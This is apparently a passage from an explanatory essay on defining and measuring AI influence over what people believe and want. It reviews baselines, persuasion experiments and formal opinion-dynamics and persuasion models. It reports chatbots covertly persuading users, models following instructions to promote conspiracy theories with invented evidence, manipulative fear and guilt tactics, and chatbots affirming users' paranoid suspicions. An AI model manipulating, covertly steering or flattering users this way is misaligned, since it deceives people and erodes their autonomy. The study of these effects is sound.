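However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting users' tastes. They also trained the third recommender on the same quantities they used to test it. The experiment therefore shows that a system can be made to stay close to a chosen baseline, but not that the baseline was a good one.

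A random feed reflects whatever is in the catalogue, so it isn't neutral. If nine videos in ten oppose the driving charge, a random feed will probably turn Nina against it. More generally, a trusted policy is also an influence, so using it as the baseline only compares one influence with another. The −10 in Nina's case would help someone choose between two assistants, but it doesn't show whether either changed her mind.

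### A limit on the difference

Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into a rule. At every step, they measure the gap between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy. The gaps may not add up to more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may exceed a cap. Suppose the budget for Nina's month is 20 points and the cap is 6.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of gaps | Largest gap | Within the limits? |
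|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 36 | 42 | 47 | 50 | | | |
| Reference: no assistant | 34 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 16 | 5 | Yes |
| Reference: the rival assistant | 38 | 46 | 54 | 60 | 23 | 10 | No |
| Reference: her view at the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 20 | No |

The limits are the same in each row, but whether the assistant stays within them depends on the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran let that policy vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention in general and what a human tutor would do in education, since a pupil is supposed to change.

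The budget counts a lasting gap again at every step. If the assistant never mentioned the charge again but Nina stayed 5 points above where she would have been, the sum would reach 21 in the fifth week and break the limit. The cap is meant to control how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits the size of the gap, which could reach its maximum in a single step. Because the rule compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to push Nina up or down by 20 points would show no gap. Natural reward evolution would detect that system's influence because it compares whole distributions.

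### Reflection and consent

The baselines so far treat some ordinary course of events as neutral, but it may not be. If Nina's newspapers were misleading her, there is no particular reason to use the 45 as the baseline. One alternative is her considered view, the kind of better-informed judgement that Yudkowsky wanted AI systems to follow.

This comparison works badly as a measure of influence. If Nina had never used the assistant, she would have been at 45, 10 points short of her considered view. The comparison would then give the assistant an influence of −10, even though it had none. Combining the two baselines makes more sense. Without the assistant she would have been 10 points from her considered view, and with it she was 5 points away, so it moved her 5 points closer.

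The 55 is also hard to estimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that inferring what people would want in such an ideal state requires a correct model of all their mistakes. There may be no single answer if what Nina would conclude depends on which arguments she heard first.

We could instead ask what she would agree to. Carroll and colleagues describe two versions of this test. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it made her better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated her into thinking so, and suggested requiring her approval both before and after. The influence of the recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist passes the first test but fails the second.

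Consent can set a limit on influence but doesn't measure it, and whether someone consents also depends on the moment we choose. Diana, tired on the couch, refuses her trainer's nudge, though she may have asked for such nudges when she signed up. If we rely on her earlier approval, we have to say how much earlier, and someone may already have influenced her by then.

### Where the baselines break down

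Suppose the newspapers play no part, and Nina's assistant and a radio host both argue for the charge. Either of them alone would have taken her from 30 to 50. As with the two colleagues who both praised the fish, removing only one of them changes nothing, so we have to apply the inaction baseline to both at once. We can then credit the pair with 20 points, but we can't tell how to divide the points between them. If we instead add each one separately to a silent month, each gets 20 points, and the total is twice the change that occurred. We could give each of them 10, but nothing that happened justifies that division. This can mislead experimenters, since a study that switches off one of two similar feeds may find no effect, and each company could then truthfully say that its own feed made no difference.

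An assistant can also influence someone by leaving things as they are. Suppose Nina gambles more than she can afford, and every Friday she tells her assistant that she is going to the casino. The assistant knows how to help people with gambling problems, but only wishes her a pleasant evening. If we count that as inaction and compare it with inaction, its influence is zero by definition. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where a person's existing course involves harm such as addiction or discrimination. The result is different if the trusted policy is to act as a good friend would, since a good friend would have said something. It is also different if we ask what Nina would want on reflection, or whether she had asked the assistant to look out for her.

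Children are a harder case. Ben liked fish at sixteen because of how his teachers had raised him to eat. A childhood without any influence would be one in which nobody fed, taught or talked to him, which would be neglect. He also had hardly any goals at the start to compare his later ones with. He was too young to consent to the influence, and if we ask him now whether he approves of it, he will judge it by the tastes and values his upbringing gave him, even after reflection.

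We can still compare one upbringing with another. If Ben rates fish at 80, but would have rated it at 40 had he gone to the school next door and 60 had he gone to an average local school, then his school's influence was +40 compared with the first and +20 compared with the second. That would be useful to parents choosing a school. But we can't measure the influence of his whole upbringing this way, because he couldn't have grown up without one.

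Adults could end up in a similar position if a system became so widespread that it affected everyone. Suppose nearly everyone in Nina's city uses the assistant, including her friends and the journalists she reads. If nobody used it, she would be at 45. If she alone gave it up, she would be at 49, because she would still hear its arguments from everyone else. An experiment that took it away from a few random people would therefore measure its influence as 1 point instead of 5. The students likewise valued TikTok differently depending on whether they quit alone or together. Comparing whole cities would help as long as one of them still didn't use the assistant.

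After that, only old records and simulations are left. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating a user's preferences when she first joined a platform, then simulating how they would have developed with a different recommender. They warn that the estimates may be poor if the different recommender would have led to behaviour very unlike that in the data. This is a serious limitation here, because a world without the system would be very unlike anything in its records.

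| Baseline | Two sufficient influencers | Leaving things as they are | A child | Nobody unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier goals | Shows the change but not who caused it | Fails | Fails | Works only with old records, and mixes in other causes |
| Inaction | Works if we remove both | Fails | Fails | Needs a simulation |
| Trusted policy | Works if we replace both | Works if that policy would have acted | Works, but only compares upbringings | Works if some community still follows that policy |
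| Limit on divergence | As for its reference policy | As for its reference policy | As for its reference policy | As for its reference policy |
| Ideal reflection | Doesn't show who caused the change | Works in principle | Doubtful | Works in principle, but nobody can observe it |
| Consent | Can judge each influence but not measure it | Depends on what she asked for | Fails | Doubtful, since the system may have shaped her consent |

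The trusted policy fares best, mainly because it doesn't require a world without influence. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the policy.

### Is the choice factual or moral?

The best case for treating it as factual is that we use each baseline to answer a different question, and each question has a true answer. Mauna Kea is about 4,200 metres high from sea level and more than 9,000 from its base on the ocean floor, and neither figure is a moral opinion. We pick the one that suits our purpose. If Nina wonders whether she would have changed her mind anyway, she needs the +5, while a council choosing between the two assistants needs the −10.

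But people often want to know about influence in order to blame someone, and then the baseline depends on that person's duties. If a swimmer drowns in front of a lifeguard who stays in his chair, we compare what he did with diving in, because that was his job, and we hold him responsible for the death. We don't hold a sunbather who can't swim responsible. Similarly, whether the assistant's silence about the casino counts as influence may depend on whether the company sold the assistant as a health coach or as a calculator.

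Researchers who classify real conversations also have to make such judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes rules for deciding when an AI system has distorted a user's value judgements. The AI system must have caused the distortion, rather than, say, therapy or a religious community. But the rules also exclude "appropriate moral correction", where a user changes her values after learning that she had her facts wrong, and they separate genuine learning from "inappropriate adoption". Two coders could therefore agree on everything that happened in a conversation and still disagree about whether the change in the user's values was appropriate.

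Some of this moral judgement can be kept separate from the measurement. Bob's recommender and Diana's trainer have exactly the same influence by the inaction baseline, because the two models have the same numbers. People who judge the cases differently can accept this and still disagree about whether the influence was legitimate. The judgement is harder to separate in the casino case, because the amount of influence itself depends on what the assistant owed Nina.

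One response is to report results against several baselines, which is informative when the results agree. In the simulated experiment, the long-term recommender did worst by both baselines, so there was no need to choose between them. Nina's four figures differ even in direction, and their average of +2.5 is meaningless. Whoever chooses the baselines can also slant the results. A company that wanted to look harmless could leave out the +20 and add a comparison with a rival whose users ended up at 51.

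It would be better to publish the five levels of support, and how each was obtained, than the differences between them. Readers could then make whichever comparison they needed. An experiment could estimate the 45 and the 60 by giving similar people no assistant or the rival one, but the 55 would remain a matter of opinion. Developers who want to penalise influence during training can't leave the choice of comparison open, because a penalty has to be a single number. Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to initial preferences and to preferences after random items. They described this as hedging their bets, but the weights were still a choice about which changes in people to discourage.

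## How much do AI systems change what people believe and want?

Experiments can estimate how much an assistant like Nina's changes people's views on average. In a preregistered experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

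Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, those effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert arguments would move someone in the middle past about 1 percent of other people, and the open conversation would move them past about 14 percent.

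The effect of covert persuasion may be small because the subject seldom came up, or because people can easily ignore a remark made in a conversation about something else. Both are also true of ordinary chatbot use. Kalla concludes that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

Covert influence seems to work better when it is built into something the person is already doing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or an AI model to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, without telling the participants. Persuasion by the AI models nearly tripled the rate at which people chose promoted books, and labelling those books as sponsored made no significant difference.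 *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes to social issues. In both studies, people were already thinking about the relevant subject, so the AI system's influence didn't depend on the subject happening to come up.

### What one conversation can do

Most experiments test open argument in a single sitting. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate it again.

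*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Randomly recruited members of the public moved people's views on British policies by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The AI models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

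The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

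Models can also make people believe things that are probably false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, they used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, had similar effects.

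Arguing against the theories changed belief by at least 40 points in 16 percent of people, compared with 7 percent for arguing in favour. The new beliefs were easy to undo. After the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, their belief in the theories fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

Even without a correction, much of the effect of a conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

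### How the comparison group changes the estimate

The *Levers* experiments show how much the measured effect of persuasion depends on the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a written message from the same model, which made it 41 percent more persuasive. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7 points, so the conversation had an effect of about 10 points compared with no persuasion, but only about 3 compared with something like a leaflet.

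Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises an American election experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but it is still a small shift.

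Costello and colleagues had no control group without persuasion. They relied on earlier studies in which people who talked to a model about an unrelated subject hardly changed their beliefs. Their comparison between the two groups, which the model argued with in opposite directions, doesn't depend on those earlier studies. Anything else that made ratings drift would have affected both groups, so the gap of about 26 points between them must come from what the model argued.

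In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that were as one-sided as the AI model, so the results measure the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. The model seemed most effective in finance and least effective in health, where one version of it was worse than the cards at strengthening what people already believed. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline in health.

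In the table, Kalla's results are percentage points on the two-answer question, and the other numbers are points on a 0–100 scale.

| Experiment | What the AI model is compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kalla, covert argument | Unmodified chatbot | 1 |
| Kalla, open argument | Unmodified chatbot | 21 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A chat about something non-political | About 13 |
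| Hackenburg and colleagues | Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| *Levers*, GPT-4o | No persuasive conversation | About 10 |
| *Levers*, GPT-4o | A written message | About 3 |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | The same people beforehand | 13.6 up or 12.1 down |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | Larger in finance and policy, mixed in health |

### Effect, capacity and tendency

Suppose we want to know how much influence Ana has over Ben. We could record how much she changed what he believes or wants today, which is a measured effect. We could ask how much she would change it if she tried as hard as she could, which is her capacity. Or we could watch how often she tries when nobody has asked her to, which is her tendency. If she can talk Ben into anything but prefers to let him choose, she has a large capacity and almost no tendency.

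Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics separately from changes of mind. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in both of their AI conditions, telling it in one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was told not to deceive. But people's beliefs and behaviour often changed about as much in both conditions.

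People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged a group of outsiders. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear because the person was already resisting.

The 8.8 percent figure is a better measure of the model's tendency to manipulate than the 30.3 percent figure, but the model still had instructions to persuade people. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would manipulate someone who had only asked for help with a tax form.

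A model's refusal to persuade can also be mistaken for an inability. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. It could change people's minds, so the result is evidence of a low tendency to mislead rather than a low capacity. Formal measures of power score capacity, so they would miss this difference.

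### What happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai during a week in December 2025. People chose to have these conversations, unlike in experiments, where researchers choose the subject and pay people to discuss it. To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations for the risk that the user would form false beliefs about reality, leave moral judgements to the AI system, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values. The study calls these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

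A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If we include moderate risks, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software development.

Chatbots most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with the user. In one group of conversations, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and the chatbot told them they were right. Unlike Ana, who gave Ben the idea of fish, the chatbot probably didn't start these suspicions, but it may have made them harder to give up.

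The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found evidence that the user had adopted a false belief, such as having acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they found evidence that the user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them. The researchers detected no cases in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. This category is the closest to a change in what someone wants, but it is also the hardest to detect, because people whose values have shifted have little reason to mention it. The researchers think their figures are probably too low.

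The study doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed anyone, because it has no comparison group. A user who believes his relatives are spying on him might have found the same encouragement in an online forum. Each rating also covers a single conversation, so the study would miss a gradual change over months. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Those users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which makes the simulated ratings Williams and colleagues used in training seem more realistic.

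### What weakens the effect

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI system, so the label was new information to almost no one.

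A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Because they saw all of this together, we can't tell which part mattered most.

A general warning about AI persuasion may protect people nearly as well as one that says which way the model will argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that developers or users can instruct a model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively. Warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 percent, and adding which way the model would argue made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

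Their experiments measure the effect of the warnings more reliably than the total effect of the model. The model almost always argued against the participant's first answer. Someone whose real view is about 70 might carelessly answer 85 the first time and 70 the second, and would then seem to have been persuaded. The average shift of 8.4 points in the group without a warning may therefore include some of these false changes. But they should be equally common in the groups with a warning, so the difference between the groups still measures the warnings' effect.

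People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI model but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought a machine has either no real opinion or a fixed one, so they saw little point in arguing. Other researchers have found no such difference, so this effect is less certain than that of disclosing the instructions. Tomaino's finding does fit one result from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose participants reported more counterarguing when they had read the instructions.

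Developers can also restrict the model itself. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to support the theory, it failed to do so, often because keeping to the facts led it to argue the other way. In the rest, it still raised belief in the theory by selecting facts that were true but suggestive.

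None of these measures fully removes the effect. The researchers tested them on people who had just seen the warning or disclosure, or on a model that had just received the instruction. Someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. A disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it.

### Whose power, and over what?

In most of these experiments, the model argued for a position because a researcher told it to. If a campaign gave the same instruction, the influence would belong largely to the campaign, as it does when a canvasser works from a script. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that power could go to whoever can afford the best models. If everyone can afford them, it could go to the companies that build them and decide what they will argue for. GPT-5.2 is a small example, since how its developer built it mattered more than the researchers' instructions. Cheap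 persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

The experiments provide much less evidence about power over what people *want*. Rating a policy expresses an attitude, and someone can approve of a policy without trying to bring it about. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to measuring what people want by letting them give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, so there is no sign that the model made people care more about the charity in any lasting way. Earlier research also found that success in changing attitudes didn't predict success in changing immediate behaviour, or the reverse.

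The results also don't establish the largest effect a system could have. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and their study doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Kalla's eight-week study is the closest comparison to the brother's year of talking to his sister, but the brother raised the subject himself instead of waiting for her to mention the house.

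Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, so AI is cheaper but not dramatically so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots.

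A weak influence that doesn't have to compete for attention could therefore change more minds than a strong one that does. Suppose a campaign sends messages to a million voters and 1.7 percent reply. If each of those 17,000 people had a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, about 3,600 would change their answer. If a million people already used a chatbot that covertly argued with them, an effect of 1 percentage point would change 10,000 answers. This assumes the 1-point effect is real, and an estimate so close to zero could be chance. Elections are sometimes decided by fewer than 10,000 votes, and the people affected would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

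An average effect can also be small because a few people are badly affected and nearly everyone else is unaffected. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about two of these, too few to noticeably change the average.

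## What mathematics of influence already exists?

An experiment can estimate how much one conversation influences one person. Researchers outside the work on POWER and empowerment have built mathematical models that address three questions this leaves open: where people's views end up if they keep influencing each other, how much a persuader could achieve with honest evidence, and whether a machine has any incentive to change its users. The oldest model dates from 1956, about half a century before empowerment was introduced.

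### Averaging opinions

John French, a social psychologist, wanted a formula for social power, meaning a person's ability to control what a group ends up thinking. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the standard model to French and to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who generalised it in 1974. People in this model hold opinions as numbers. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average:

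New xᵢ = the sum, over all people j, of wᵢⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is person j's current opinion and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it. The weights each person gives, including the weight on their own opinion, add up to 1.

Suppose Ana rates the canteen's fish at 90 out of 100, Ben rates it at 40, and they talk once a day. Each time, Ana gives Ben's rating a weight of 0.1 and her own 0.9, while Ben gives Ana's rating 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one day she is at 85 and he is at 60, and after two days they are at 82.5 and 70. The gap halves every day, and both ratings approach 80.

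The final rating of 80 is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40. With these weights, Ana's first rating always counts for 0.8 of the final one and Ben's for 0.2, whatever the two ratings were. These shares are their social power. We can find them without calculating each day's ratings by looking for shares that stay the same from one round to the next. In each round, a tenth of Ana's share passes to Ben and four tenths of Ben's share passes to Ana. The shares stay the same when these two amounts are equal, so 0.1 × Ana's share = 0.4 × Ben's share. Ana's share is therefore four times Ben's, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.

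Ana's social power depends only on the ratio between the two weights. If they were 0.01 and 0.04, it would still be 0.8, but agreement would take much longer. If she never listened to Ben, her social power would be 1, however little he listened to her. In larger groups, social power also depends on who listens. As *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains, people are influential when other influential people listen to them.

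An opinion in this model can be an attitude as well as a belief, so Ana can get credit for changing Ben's taste for fish, which she can't under POWER.

### People who hold on to their first view

In DeGroot's model, people in a connected group usually end up agreeing, which real groups often don't. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore let people stay attached to where they began. In the version that *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses, each person has a stubbornness s between 0 and 1:

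New opinion = (1 − s) × the weighted average + s × the person's first opinion

If Ana and Ben both have a stubbornness of 0.5 and keep the same weights, she ends at about 87 and he ends at about 53. Ana's first rating makes up 4/15 of Ben's final one, while Ben's makes up only 1/15 of hers, so the model scores influence in each direction separately. Without Ana, Ben would have stayed at 40, so by the inaction baseline she moved him about 13 points, compared with 40 points in the first model.

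When the talking stops, Ben keeps his new opinion for good in DeGroot's model but drifts back to his first one in Friedkin and Johnsen's. The second model fits the persuasion experiments better, since most of their effect had disappeared after some months, though people may just have forgotten the arguments.

Small changes in stubbornness can greatly change the outcome. If Ben's stubbornness is 0.01 and Ana's is 0, both end up at 40, and Ana's social power falls from 0.8 to 0. But this takes hundreds of days. They first nearly agree on 80, then move slowly down to Ben's original rating, so anyone who looked only at the final shares of social power would be badly wrong about the first few months.

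French defined power as a capacity, the greatest force A can bring to bear on B minus the greatest resistance B can put up. Robert Dahl quotes this definition in *The Concept of Power*. The weights in the model, however, describe how much Ben actually listens to Ana, so social power predicts her actual effect. We can read it as a capacity only if we imagine Ana choosing which rating to put forward. If she exaggerated by 10 points, the final rating would then move by 8.

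Somebody also has to supply the weights. In *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025) note that computing social power typically requires knowledge of the whole network. They designed a procedure that lets people estimate their own power from what their neighbours tell them. But even if we knew every weight, we wouldn't know why Ben gives Ana a weight of 0.4, which is most of what we wanted to know about her.

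One extension, *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017), lets the weights change. People begin each new topic by giving their own view as much weight as it had in the last consensus. After discussing the fish, Ana would give her own view a weight of 0.8 and Ben would give his 0.2. Her view would therefore have a weight of 0.8 again in the consensus on the next topic, even if she knew nothing about it.

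### An AI system that everyone consults

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to DeGroot's model. The system starts with no opinion. It learns a weighted average of people's beliefs and gives it back to them, and they average it into their own. The next version then learns from people the previous one has already influenced.

Suppose Ana and Ben now each give the system a weight of 0.2 and scale down their other weights so that each person's weights still sum to 1. The system learns equally from both of them, and each new answer is 80 percent fresh data and 20 percent its previous answer. Ana's share of the final rating falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and they agree on 75 instead of 80. If the system learned only from Ana, her share would rise to 0.87 and they would agree on about 83.

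French's measure gives the AI system no social power in either case, because Ana's and Ben's shares already add up to 1. Yet the system moved the result by 5 points in one case and by 3 points in the opposite direction in the other. Whoever chose its training data decided the direction but doesn't appear in French's model.

Acemoglu and colleagues study beliefs about a fact, and they treat everyone's first belief as equally good evidence. The best joint estimate is then the plain average, which is 65 here. By that standard, the system that learned from both people helped, and the one that learned only from Ana did harm. Their main result applies when designers don't know exactly who listens to whom. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting the training data improve the group's beliefs across a range of plausible societies. If it updates too fast, no weighting does this,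 except perhaps by chance. In their model, several local systems, each learning from people who know about a particular topic, do better than one system for everybody.

Other researchers use these formulas to describe language models talking to each other. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits both formulas to such networks. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), every language model tested distorted beliefs a little when it put them into words. When agents gave up their first views easily, one-sided distortions built up until the group was confidently wrong. Stubborn agents running on the same language models ended up much closer to the right answer.

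A weakness of all these models is that nobody in them plans. Ana, for example, states her rating and waits. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that the models therefore can't represent a coordinated AI campaign, and recommends games in which the influencer moves first and anticipates how people will respond.

### Choosing what someone will learn

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models how far a sender can steer a receiver who is fully rational and knows exactly what the sender is doing. In its main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

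The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
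|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of guilt, given the result | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. The prosecutor has told no lies and hidden no results, and the judge's beliefs are exactly as strong as the evidence warrants. The prosecutor gets his way by arranging for her to be certain of innocence when she acquits, which is more certainty than she needs, and only just convinced of guilt when she convicts.

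The one limit on him is that her beliefs must average out to the belief she started with:

The sum, over all beliefs the evidence can produce, of probability × belief = the prior belief

Here that is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The formula also gives the highest conviction rate he can achieve, which is the prior divided by the level of belief she requires, or 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent. A more demanding listener lowers that limit. If she required 90 percent certainty, he could get only a third of defendants convicted.

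The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she could acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent people. With it, she is right about 30 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. She can convict or acquit with or without the investigation, so her POWER over the verdict stays at 2/3.

The 60 percent is the most the sender can achieve with a rational receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would gain him more, even one that let him lie, because she would allow for the lies. They also show that letting him withhold results makes no difference, as long as she knows which test he ran and can verify what he reports. Ana's silence about the fish bones worked on Ben because he didn't expect her to leave anything out.

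Real listeners aren't fully rational, so the limit doesn't hold for them. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing, meaning messages that can move beliefs in ways the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose a gloomy speech about crime leaves the judge thinking that 40 percent of defendants are guilty, when the true figure is still 30. The prosecutor could then use a test that points to guilt for two thirds of the innocent, and the judge would convict about 77 percent of defendants.

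The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior belief precisely. If she had started at 29 percent instead of 30, the original test would leave her just short of 50 percent, and she would acquit everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior belief. The judge must also trust the prosecutor to report whatever the test finds. Language models might be able to earn this trust within a conversation. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader explains in ordinary language how it selects its information, instead of committing beforehand.

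Some of the prosecutor's advantage comes from moving first. If the judge could announce first that she would convict only people whose guilt was certain, the prosecutor's best reply would be a complete investigation, since 30 convictions are better than none. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five language models on such problems and kept the two whose answers matched established theory. Experiments with those two supported the idea that a sender such as the prosecutor does well partly because he makes the first proposal.

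All of this concerns beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from changing what the receiver gets out of each outcome, so the judge wants correct verdicts throughout. Ana could use the prosecutor's method to make Ben think the fish was fresh, but the model doesn't cover her giving him a taste for fish.

### Does the system gain by changing someone?

The third kind of mathematics starts from the influencer's objective. Developers can look for an incentive to influence people by tracing a path through a diagram of causes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this test exact, using causal influence diagrams that connect a decision, the things it affects and the utility the system is trying to maximise.

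The system can have an instrumental control incentive over something, call it X, exactly when the diagram contains this path:

Decision → X → utility

Suppose a site that tries to maximise clicks can show Nina a mixed feed or a polarising one.

| Feed | Clicks, with the opinions a mixed feed would give her | Clicks, with the opinions this feed gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50 | 50 |
| Polarising | 40 | 90 |

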